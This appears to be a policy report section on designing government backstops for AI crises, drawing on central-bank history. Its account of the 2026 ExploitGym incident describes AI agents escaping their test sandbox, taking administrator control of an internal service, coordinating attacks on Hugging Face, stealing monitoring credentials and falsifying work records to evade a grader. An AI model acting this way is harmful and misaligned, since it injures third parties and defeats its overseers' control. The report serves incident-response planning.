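For these three crises, a fire service or an epidemic response looks like a better model than a lender. A fire service puts out fires whatever anyone believes about it, and it doesn't require collateral. An epidemic response also traces further cases and isolates those it finds, which suits a system that copies itself or an attack that spreads between networks. The *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 is a precedent for an industrial accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services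 and funds, even if they ultimately paid the money back.

The fire-service view seems right that speed, equipment and trained people will matter more than reassurance in the response itself. But it leaves out how operators, customers and officials behave during the response, and the comparison with lending still has some value for understanding that behavior.

### Where the comparison breaks down

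An AI backstop cannot create chips on demand the way a central bank creates money. In the hospital example, a fully credible guarantee would require controlling enough capacity for another 60 hospitals, most of which might never use it.

The best reply is that lenders of last resort have often faced a similar limit. The Bank of England calmed panics even though its reserve was finite and the law capped its notes, and no central bank could manufacture gold. But the limit has also caused failures. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, people who feared a devaluation of the dollar in 1933 drew so much gold out of the Federal Reserve that the New York Fed ran short and urged the government to close every bank in the country. A holder of reserved compute could also take over chips that other people are using. That could work well if one hospital system is in trouble, but badly if the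 whole economy needs defensive capacity in the same week.

A promise also fails to deter a malfunctioning system. Gruetzemacher suggests that it might deter one that was planning to seize control, since strong preparations would make it harder for the system to judge its chances. This is speculative, and it does not apply to accidents. He argues more persuasively that officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know it will do only manageable harm. By the same reasoning, a hospital manager who knows that a substitute is available may report a fault sooner. In both cases the promise works by changing what people do, as it does with bank depositors.

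The remaining difference between lending and shutdown is that only lending keeps the service running. Finance has also used shutdowns. Noahpinion's *An Econ Nobel for research that saved the world* counts Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 bank holiday as a success, though not one to repeat often. The closure of the New York Stock Exchange in 1914 contributed to a cash shortage, which emergency currency then relieved.

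That pairing is probably the best model for AI. An order to turn off a model that hospitals use might stop the fourth crisis in the table, but it would create the second, the sudden loss of a model. Whoever holds the shutdown authority therefore needs a substitute service ready, or the order may do more harm than the fault.

AI crises also may not be urgent enough to need a backstop. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability, argues that slow government action may be less catastrophic after an AI incident than in a pandemic or financial crisis, which weakens the case for unconditional public cover. This is reasonable for compensation, which victims can receive months later, but hard to accept for a hospital that has no working systems and needs help immediately.

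### How crisis planners sort scenarios

Apollo Research based its three degrees of loss of control, which range from deviation to extinction, on a review of 130 works. It first looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome, then kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of these end in human extinction, two in an engineered pandemic and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and human manipulation.

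The researchers put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so none describes the smaller emergencies that a new backstop would probably face first. The researchers acknowledge that extinction may also be overrepresented in the list because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

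The most useful thing for a backstop's designer to know about a scenario is how hard the harm would be to interrupt. Apollo Research had no separate data on this and used the same cost estimate as for severity. Its sorting therefore shows how bad each scenario would be, but very little about whether responders could stop it.

Mengesha and colleagues list what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They distrust plans that start from the most likely threat. Pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19. Defence planners already use capability-based planning, which involves identifying abilities that would help in many different futures.

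Their library has nearly 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario for every combination. This guards against a lopsided collection like the one American emergency planners once used, in which 12 of 15 scenarios were about terrorism.

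A capability in this scheme is an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, the raters judged whether a capability applied, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A capability is "no-regret" in a scenario if it helps at least partly and has no severe side effects.

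The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. Institutional mobilisation and joint international action ranked highest on the no-regret measure and under most other rules a government might use to set priorities. The order changed under a standard that counted only capabilities that could alter the course of a crisis without severe side effects. Containing deployed systems met that standard in 32 per cent of scenarios, the highest share of any capability, while institutional mobilisation met it in 4 per cent.

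Governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what a crisis would demand and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle part of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that lacked one of them might fail despite having the others. In a scenario about winning the race to artificial general intelligence, none of the 13 was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that this might be a gap in their list, or a sign that emergency response is the wrong approach to the problem. The second explanation would fit the verdict on developers who will not pause.

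They treat these rankings as tentative, and one of their conventions may have favoured coordination. Raters assumed that whatever a capability hands over to already exists, so mobilising institutions could score well even if those institutions would in reality have no means of containment. Governments could still follow two of their recommendations at little cost, by naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking their working relationships with AI laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, responders built these relationships after the crisis had begun.

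## How fast a backstop must act

Even a capacity that suits a crisis is useless unless it takes effect before the harm spreads. In that time, somebody must detect a signal and interpret it, a person with authority must decide what to do, and others must carry out the decision.

Suppose an intruder controls one machine, and the number under its control doubles every six hours. The intruder will control 16 machines if the response takes 24 hours in total, but only four if it takes 12. Saving an hour has the same effect in any of the four steps, so a designer should start with the longest step.

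Central banks have had to act faster because runs happen quickly. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's response to the market panic of March 2020 shows how much a central bank can shorten each step, and which steps stay slow.

### The Federal Reserve in March and April 2020

As COVID-19 spread, investors who wanted cash sold corporate bonds. Investment-grade bonds, the debts of companies that rating agencies consider safe, lost about 20 per cent of their value, roughly as much as the stock market. The fall was easy to detect because prices are public, but it was harder to tell whether investors feared that companies would default or simply needed money.

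*When Selling Becomes Viral*, by Haddad, Moreira and Muir, separates insolvency from illiquidity by comparing bonds with credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a company defaults. Google had nearly $120 billion in cash, yet in March the spread on one of its bonds, the extra interest it paid over government debt, rose from about 0.25 percentage points to about 1.5. The cost of insuring against a Google default barely moved. If investment-grade bonds had followed the price of default insurance, they would have lost 6 per cent instead of 20. Most of these borrowers were sound, but the market for their debt was illiquid.

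The Federal Reserve announced its measures in quick succession, but took much longer to start buying corporate bonds.

| Date in 2020 | Measure |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Interest rates cut to zero; large-scale bond purchases begin |
| 17 March | Commercial Paper Funding Facility and Primary Dealer Credit Facility revived |
| 18 March | Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility |
| 23 March | Two corporate bond facilities announced; lending against asset-backed securities revived |
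| 9 April | Corporate bond facilities enlarged; new facilities for cities and for small-business loans |
| 12 May | First purchases of exchange-traded funds that hold corporate bonds |
| 16 June | First purchases of individual corporate bonds |
| 29 June | Facility for newly issued bonds opens |

The Federal Reserve's measures of 17 and 18 March mostly supported dealers and short-term lending markets, much as its measures in 2008 had. Having old programmes to revive probably saved time. But Haddad and colleagues found that the March measures hardly moved corporate bond prices, because the heaviest selling seems to have come from investors such as mutual funds. Officials can decide faster with a ready-made tool, but having one may also lead them to treat a new crisis like the last one.

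On 23 March the Federal Reserve used its emergency lending power to promise, for the first time, to buy corporate bonds. It bought its first bond funds after 50 days and its first individual bonds after 85, and opened its facility for newly issued bonds after 98. Haddad and colleagues estimate that investment-grade bond prices rose 7 per cent immediately after the promise. Boyarchenko, Kovner and Shachar (2020), in *It's What You Say and What You Buy*, estimate that average spreads fell by almost 100 basis points in three days, and by more than 60 again after the announcement of 9 April.

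By early June the Federal Reserve had bought almost no corporate bonds. The terms of 9 April raised the Treasury's capital in the two facilities from $10 billion to $75 billion and allowed them to buy up to $750 billion. They eventually bought about $14 billion, less than 2 per cent of the ceiling. The purchases had a much smaller effect. Boyarchenko and colleagues found that, around each purchase, spreads on the bonds bought directly narrowed by about 6 basis points more than spreads on other bonds. Gilchrist, Wei and colleagues, in *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk*, measured an extra fall in spreads of 11 basis points at the time of purchase, of which 3 remained six to eight hours later.

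### Why an announcement could move prices

Investors in a bond fund can withdraw their money on any day, but the fund may struggle to sell its bonds that fast. Suppose a fund holds a bond that will eventually pay 100, and its manager fears it will fetch only 80 next month. She might accept 85 today. If the central bank promises to buy such bonds next month at 98, she has no reason to accept 85. Other investors will pay more than that because they know they can resell, so the price recovers even though the central bank has bought nothing.

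Gilchrist and colleagues describe this kind of promise as a put option, a right to sell that protects its holder against the worst outcomes. They attribute almost all of the fall in spreads to a lower price of risk rather than to lower expected defaults. In their model, the 23 March announcement offset nearly three-quarters of the jump in investors' risk aversion. They conclude that a central bank that markets trust "can do less and still deliver on its promise".

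The effect of the promise to buy bonds is hard to isolate because the Federal Reserve announced several other measures the same morning. One way around this is to compare bonds the facility was allowed to buy, which had five years or less left to run, with bonds it was not. Boyarchenko and colleagues found that spreads on eligible bonds fell by almost 70 basis points more than on others. Gilchrist and colleagues object that investors had sold short-dated bonds hardest because they were the easiest to sell, so these bonds would have rebounded most anyway. After allowing for this, they found that bonds just inside the five-year limit did no better than bonds just outside it.

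If Gilchrist and colleagues are right, the promise helped the whole investment-grade market, not only the listed bonds. That would make it a more impressive backstop, but the unlisted bonds, which were the best control group, could no longer serve as one. The strongest remaining evidence may be the price movements right after the announcement. Haddad and colleagues found that investment-grade bonds jumped while high-yield bonds, shares and government bonds hardly moved. General relief about the economy would have moved those other prices too.

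The announcement stopped the panic and gave the Federal Reserve about three months to set up the facilities, but it still had to open them. According to Boyarchenko and colleagues, eligible companies paid more than usual to issue new bonds until the facilities were operating. Dealers who could trade with the facility also bought more bonds from their customers than other dealers did, but only after it began trading.

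This worked because the sellers were people who could hear the announcement and change their minds. If an AI agent is already breaking into a computer, responders have to complete all four steps before the harm is done. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented test of whether they can.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using an exercise called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models, one of them an unreleased research model, could hack. Agents running on these models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They appear to have been looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the following dates come from the technical report OpenAI published that August.

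On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and noticed that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the same service and took it down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI disconnected the service and repaired the flaw. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board that responders had seen on 27 June.

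The agents had internet access from the first minutes of 8 July. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 July and 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation that afternoon. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents were the attacker.

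OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 23 July its staff reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family.

| Interval | Length | Unfinished step |
|---|---|---|
| First alert (27 June) to internet access (8 July) | 11 days | Interpretation and decision |
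| Internet access to first data taken from Hugging Face (11 July) | 3 days | Detection |
| Internet access to OpenAI's next alert (19 July) | 11½ days | Detection |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) to the connection with OpenAI (20 July) | 4 days | Interpretation |
| Alert on 19 July to the first runs being stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes | Interpretation and decision |
| Connection to the reported shutdown of related models (23 July) | 3 days | Execution |
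| Reported shutdown to the last checkpoint (29 July) | 6 days | Execution |

Responders had about three days after the agents reached the internet to prevent the break-in. OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its agents were responsible. Even the five and a half hours on 19 July were enough for agents to take control of one of the machines the test environment ran on and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

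Hugging Face also had trouble interpreting its warnings. According to the company's account, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together. About 7,700 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on 11 July, a Saturday. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also reports that AI analysis of the attacker's log took hours where people would usually have needed days, although the hosted models the company first tried refused to help.

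### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which some 700 joined the attack. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. The share of active agents taking part then climbed from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths, with hundreds switching to the attack around midday. A responder who judged the threat by its size that morning would have badly underestimated it by the afternoon.

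The biggest interruption of the attack before 13 July may have been an accident. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all 11 of the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but they do not know why, and OpenAI's report does not describe any deliberate intervention at that time.

The mass stop was also incomplete. About 5,000 of the 17,600 actions date from 12 and 13 July, most of them presumably after the stop, and the remaining agents went on to copy some of Hugging Face's private source code. They lost access only when Hugging Face locked them out. One agent took the lockout for a temporary fault and decided to wait until the service recovered. Anyone designing a shutdown should expect that stopping most of the agents will not stop the attack, and that any left running may try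 again.

The investigation shows how long a full interpretation can take. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. OpenAI's own response was outside their scope, so the dates of that response come mainly from the company's account. The public had to wait longer. On 29 July, Forlini noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) that nobody outside OpenAI knew when the company had realised its models were responsible. OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), more than five weeks after it had made the connection.

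### Which step a government power would have shortened

An order to shut the system down, the power people usually have in mind, would have saved very little time here. No official could have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack that OpenAI did not know about. Once it did know, it stopped the evaluation without being told to. The slow part of execution was finding every copy of the model. An order would not have made the last checkpoint easier to find, although an up-to-date register of running models might have. A shutdown order would matter more with a developer that understood the danger and refused to act.

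A rule about when to stop might have achieved the most. If OpenAI had been required to halt any evaluation in which agents were getting around their restrictions, it would have had to stop after the alert of 27 June, 11 days before the agents reached the internet. But a halt alone might only have delayed the attack. OpenAI did pause its cyber evaluations in early July, but it restarted them after fixing the flaw it had found, and the agents soon found another. The rule would also have to specify what a developer must explain before restarting, which in this case would have included the message board.

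Detection might have been the easiest step to improve. According to OpenAI, the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe, but it had not applied them to this internal test. If OpenAI had been required to monitor internal tests as closely as public products, the alert of 19 July could have come up to 11 days earlier.

A duty to report incidents to a common body could have shortened interpretation. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the internet address of one of OpenAI's servers. An agency with that information and the power to demand an explanation might have identified OpenAI before 19 July. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but it could have prevented the further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The gain depends on the agency reading such reports within a day or so.

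OpenAI now plans to do some of this itself. It is writing rules that tie required responses to the severity of a signal, and it intends to decide in advance who may pause or end an activity. These plans address the steps that failed, but the company would still judge its own signals.

### Automatic triggers

If people decide too slowly during a crisis, one remedy is for them to decide beforehand. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue for this in finance. They expect AI to speed up financial crises, and want the central bank to set the conditions and terms of emergency lending in advance, so that lending starts automatically when the conditions are met.

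Their reasoning builds on a game-theoretic model from Danielsson (2024), also written with Uthemann. In the model, AI worsens existing financial weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash, but creates no new kinds. It worsens them because AI systems process information quickly and many of them learn from the same data. Each system also does better by selling if it expects the others to sell. Depositors reason the same way in a bank run, but AI systems could act on that reasoning in less time than officials need to arrange a call.

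In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, Danielsson (2025) proposes pairing the automatic facilities with AI systems at the central bank that communicate directly with those of private firms. These links would shorten the time needed to detect and interpret a crisis, and the automatic trigger would nearly eliminate the time needed to decide on a response. A publicly known trigger might also prevent some runs, for the same reason that the announcement of 23 March calmed the bond market.

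The events of 2020 partly support the idea of a trigger. Bond prices had been falling for about three weeks before the Federal Reserve promised to buy bonds, and a trigger could have saved much of that time. But a trigger needs terms set in advance, and the Federal Reserve changed its terms after 17 days. On 9 April it admitted companies that had been investment-grade when the facilities were announced but had since lost that rating. Fixed terms would have excluded these companies, so officials would still need the power to change the terms.

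Firms can also game triggers. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI helps firms to optimise against regulations, and firms could do the same with a published trigger. Boyarchenko and colleagues cite evidence that European companies adjusted the bonds they issued to qualify for purchases by the European Central Bank, but found no sign of this in the American programme. People may also rush to act before an automatic halt. If everyone knows that trading stops when prices have fallen 7 per cent, a fall of 5 per cent is a reason to sell immediately.

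AI agents may also try to evade a trigger. Many of the agents in the ExploitGym test believed that an automated grader would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, and they spent days looking for ways to falsify those records. OpenAI apparently used no such grader. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records they assessed, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. A shutdown trigger would therefore be safer if it relied on something the agents cannot edit, such as network traffic measured from outside their environment.

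Automatic help is easier to defend than automatic shutdown. Danielsson warns in *AI and financial stability* (2025) that shutting down an AI could cause more disruption if other systems depend on it. A central bank that lends by mistake against good collateral gets its money back, but shutting down a hospital's model by mistake may cause harm that can't be undone.

A rough calculation shows when an automatic trigger makes sense. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm a real crisis would do while people deliberated, and F the harm a needless stop would do. Stopping automatically is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)F. Suppose people need six hours to decide and a real crisis does 10 units of harm an hour, so H is 60. If only one alarm in 20 is real, an automatic stop is worthwhile as long as a needless one does less than about 3.2 units of harm. Pausing an internal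 test might do 1 unit, so it should be automatic. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use might do 50, so an automatic stop would make sense only if more than about 45 per cent of alarms were real.

The calculation overstates the value of human judgement because it assumes that people make the right choice after six hours, and on 27 June they made the wrong one. A trigger set to respond to that alert would have stopped the evaluation. How strongly this supports using triggers depends on how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had correctly dismissed, which nobody outside the company knows. If there were hundreds, researchers would soon have found a way to switch the trigger off. A regulator could require developers to log every alert, what they decided and what caused it, and then use that record to set the threshold.

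## Legal authority: what the financial record shows

A warning is little use if nobody has the legal power to act on it. Emergency powers in finance have taken three forms. In the nineteenth century, British ministers invited the Bank of England to break the law and promised to ask Parliament to forgive the breach. In 1932, the US Congress gave the Federal Reserve a broad standing power. Congress narrowed that power in 2010, after the Federal Reserve had used it to rescue individual firms.

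### Permission to break the law

The Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank of England issue up to £14 million in notes against securities, a limit that later rose slightly, and required it to hold gold or silver against every further note. The Act also split the Bank into an issue department, which held the metal, and a banking department, which lent from its own reserve of notes. The banking department could therefore run out of notes while the issue department still had plenty of gold. This nearly happened in 1857, according to letters and accounts reprinted in *The English Banking System* (Withers and Palgrave, 1910). On the night of 12 November, the banking department had £581,000 left, while the issue department held about £6.5 million in gold.

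On 25 October 1847 the prime minister and the chancellor of the exchequer wrote to the Bank, recommending that it lend more on approved security, at 8 per cent or higher. They said that if this took the Bank over the limit, they would ask Parliament for an act of indemnity to protect it from the legal consequences. Any extra profit should go to the public. Ministers sent similar letters on 12 November 1857 and 11 May 1866, both with a minimum rate of 10 per cent.

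The Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857, when a small breach of the law supported a great deal of lending. The chancellor, George Cornewall Lewis, gave the Commons the daily figures (Hansard, *HC Deb 04 December 1857 vol 148 cc145-226*). The Bank created £2 million in extra notes but kept more than half of them in reserve. Notes in the public's hands exceeded the limit by £186,000 on 13 November and by £928,000 a week later, but the excess had gone by 1 December. Over roughly the same period, the Bank lent £12.6 million.

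Huang and Thomas describe in *The ghost of crises past, present and future* how the panic of 1847 ended almost as soon as the letter appeared. The Bank never needed the extra notes, and it stayed within the limit in 1866 too. But the 1847 letter may get too much credit. Lewis told the Commons that the worst had passed before ministers sent it, though he had an interest in making 1857 look like the harder case.

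Sir Robert Peel, who designed the Act, foresaw that somebody might have to break it in a crisis. A former governor of the Bank recalled him saying that men willing to take the responsibility would probably be found. This approach keeps the rule in full force in ordinary times and discourages ministers from suspending it lightly, since they must then defend themselves in Parliament.

The drawback is that nobody can count on permission in advance. Palgrave, who lived through the crisis of 1866, thought that doubt about whether the government would act had greatly increased the anxiety. Lewis admitted that the limit made a panic worse, because people watched the reserve shrink and hurried to get a share. The suspension of 1866 also alarmed foreigners, some of whom thought the Bank had stopped paying in gold.

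After the crisis of 1847, a House of Lords committee wanted to write a power of suspension into the Act, but a Commons committee preferred to let ministers break the law and answer for it. Lewis expected little practical difference, because later ministers would have two precedents to follow. Huang and Thomas suggest that people came to expect suspension, and that this probably helped calm later crises. By then the letters worked much like a standing power, but without enforceable conditions. Huang and Thomas found no evidence that the government ever collected the extra profits, and the Bank's dividends typically rose after each crisis.

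A promise of indemnity would have limited use in an AI crisis because it works only on parties that are willing to act. The Bank wanted to lend, and the letters removed an obstacle. A similar letter might persuade a cloud company to give responders data that its contracts oblige it to keep private, but it could not make an unwilling developer turn off a model.

### The Federal Reserve's standing power

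Section 13(3) of the US Federal Reserve Act permits emergency lending beyond ordinary banks. The version in force in 2008 covered loans to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five members of the Federal Reserve Board had to approve. The regional Reserve Bank making the loan needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks, and the borrower had to provide security "to the satisfaction of" that Reserve Bank. Congress set no limit on the amount, did not require borrowers to be solvent, and gave nobody outside the Federal Reserve a veto.

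The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) calls the provision obscure and notes that the Federal Reserve had not used it to lend to financial firms other than banks since the 1930s. On 14 March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to run out of cash, the Board used the provision to authorise a loan that kept the firm open over the weekend, during which JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it. To make the purchase possible, the New York Fed then lent about $29 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane LLC, which took over $30 billion of Bear Stearns's least attractive assets.

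Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* quotes Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as saying that these actions went to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". A Cato Institute essay goes further, arguing that the Federal Reserve had no apparent authority to set up companies like Maiden Lane. The Federal Reserve's lawyers relied on the fact that, formally, it had made a secured loan.

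The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 without a rescue. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG).

### Could the Federal Reserve have saved Lehman?

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, told Congress that the Fed could only make short-term loans against adequate collateral (Bernanke 2010). Lehman, he said, needed new capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts, which no agency could lawfully provide. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and New York Fed head Timothy Geithner also thought the hole in Lehman's finances was too big. According to The Independent's *Bernanke: Fed could do nothing to save Lehman*, he added that a loan would have failed and cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars.

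Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, testified in *Too Big to Fail* that the British bank Barclays was ready to buy Lehman but could not guarantee Lehman's trading debts until Barclays' shareholders had voted. The vote might take months, and British regulators would not waive it. The New York Fed had no power to give an unsecured, unlimited guarantee in the meantime. If it had lent to Lehman without a buyer, creditors would have taken the money and left. In Baxter's view, AIG was different because it could pledge its sound insurance businesses.

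Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, argues from Lehman's accounts that the Federal Reserve did have the legal authority to lend to it. On realistic valuations, Lehman had assets and debts of about $570 billion each. Of the debts, $115 billion was unsecured and not due for at least a year, so even if every other creditor had demanded payment at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion and could have pledged assets worth $570 billion.

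The margin in this worst case is smaller than it looks, because lenders normally lend less than collateral is worth. Lehman could have borrowed enough only if the Federal Reserve had been willing to lend about 80 cents per dollar of assets, some of which were hard to value. Ball's more likely case is stronger, because he estimates that $88 billion would have kept Lehman open for weeks or months and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing programme for securities dealers already accepted as collateral.

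Ball also doubts that the law was the real reason for the decision. He found no discussion of legal barriers in the available records from before the bankruptcy. Eight days after it, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He first cited inadequate collateral two weeks later and has since said that he regrets the earlier explanation. When the inquiry asked him how large the shortfall was, he did not give a figure. Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision, despite having no legal authority over the Federal Reserve's lending, and that he was worried about becoming "Mr. Bailout". Baxter's testimony partly supports this, since he recalled Paulson opening the 12 September meeting by ruling out public money.

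The two sides are partly answering different questions. Baxter is probably right that the Federal Reserve could not have guaranteed all of Lehman's trading debts. But Ball shows that it could have considered a large secured loan, and the law's wording gave it wide discretion to decide that the security was good enough. It is much less certain that the loan would have saved Lehman. Lending alone did not stop a run in any of the 22 single-firm rescues that Kelly and colleagues studied, though a loan might have kept Lehman open until Barclays' shareholders voted.

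The Federal Reserve's treatment of other firms also weakens its explanation. It accepted shares in AIG's private insurance companies as collateral, though Ball points out that these were hard to value and might have been worth less than the loan. It refused to let Lehman's London branch borrow from its programme for dealers, then a week later let the London branches of Goldman Sachs and other dealers do so. The legal standard was vague enough that officials could rescue one firm, refuse another, and say in both cases that they were following the law.

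### AIG's shareholders go to court

The AIG loan raised the opposite question, whether the Federal Reserve had taken too much in return for its help. The Fed initially charged about 12 per cent interest, and the government also received a 79.9 per cent stake in the company. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars.

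In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had taken its stake in AIG illegally. He reasoned that Section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to charge interest but not to demand ownership of the borrower. He also found that the government had treated AIG much more harshly than other firms. But he awarded Starr nothing, because he concluded that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

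An appeals court threw out the ruling against the government in May 2017. It held that any claim over the stake belonged to AIG, so a shareholder could not bring it. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The judges therefore did not decide whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully demand shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, which left this basic question about the power's scope unresolved almost ten years after the loan.

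### How Congress narrowed the power

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 kept the trigger, the five votes and the collateral requirement. It limited lending, previously open to an "individual, partnership, or corporation", to participants in a programme "with broad-based eligibility". The current text, which the Federal Reserve publishes, excludes any programme designed to help one company avoid bankruptcy. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance, and the Federal Reserve must report to two congressional committees within seven days of authorising help and every 30 days while loans are outstanding. The Federal Reserve (2015) told Congress that the changes had removed its authority to lend in order to aid a failing firm.

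Insolvent borrowers are also ineligible, but the statute defines insolvency as being in bankruptcy or a similar legal proceeding. Lehman was not insolvent by that definition until it filed for bankruptcy. Today, the ban on single-company rescues would rule out a loan designed for Lehman. A loan from a programme open to all dealers, which Ball says would have been enough, might still be lawful. The statutory test avoids the hard valuation problem that divides Ball and Bernanke, but some firms whose debts exceed their assets can pass it.

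Congress also made Paulson's informal influence official by giving the Treasury secretary a veto. This puts an elected government behind decisions that might cost taxpayers money, but it also requires two institutions to agree quickly.

### The narrowed power in 2020

The requirement for Treasury approval caused no obvious delay in March 2020, probably because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve wanted the same thing. Collateral was a harder problem, because most corporate bonds are unsecured and the law now requires enough security to protect taxpayers from losses.

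The Treasury solved this by providing money to absorb the first losses. By April its capital in the two corporate bond facilities was a tenth of what they could buy, so the Federal Reserve would be safe unless losses exceeded 10 per cent. The original promise of 23 March relied on an existing Treasury fund. Four days later Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law that made $454 billion available to support Federal Reserve lending. Officials had therefore used an existing power to make a promise before Congress voted the money needed to carry it out in full.

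The power supported a wider range of lending after Congress narrowed it than it had in 2008, including help for cities and medium-sized businesses. Congress had restricted help for individual firms but left plenty of room to help whole markets.

Under the CARES Act, the Treasury's authority to make new loans and investments was due to lapse on 31 December 2020. On 19 November the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, announced that the Federal Reserve lending facilities that used CARES Act money would close on that date, and asked the Federal Reserve to return the unused funds. The Federal Reserve publicly objected that the economy still needed the backstop, but agreed to return the money. Mnuchin said that Congress had intended the programmes to end. His critics argued that the deadline applied only to new Treasury investments, so facilities that already had their money could go on lending.

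Congress then settled the matter in a spending law of 27 December, which took back about $429 billion and barred the Treasury from using its own emergency fund to revive most of the same programmes. One facility for medium-sized businesses stayed open until 8 January to process late applications. The economic case for continuing the programmes was debatable, but the earlier law should not have left two agencies to argue during a pandemic about what its expiry date meant.

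### Was narrowing the power a mistake?

Walker (2016), in *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis*, argues that the Dodd-Frank Act left the financial system much more vulnerable. He credits the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG with helping to prevent a collapse, but the Federal Reserve could not repeat them today. He would let it lend to a single firm again, at a penalty rate, if the firm was solvent and offered good collateral. Geithner likewise thought the Act's biggest problem was too little rescue authority, and Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, opposed cutting its discretion further.

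The first argument for the limits is moral hazard, since creditors have less reason to watch a large firm if they expect a rescue. The requirement for broad eligibility also makes it harder for officials to favour particular firms, and an unelected body that appears to do so may lose the public support its powers depend on. *Guarantor of Last Resort* links anger at the 2008 rescues to later political upheavals. Sheila Bair, who ran the federal deposit insurer during the crisis, wanted even tighter rules on the Federal Reserve. Scott and Kortje (2025), in *Lender of Last Resort: Lessons from the 2023 Banking Crisis*, recommend limiting Section 13(3) programmes to financial companies without substantial credit risk, which would have ruled out much of the 2020 lending.

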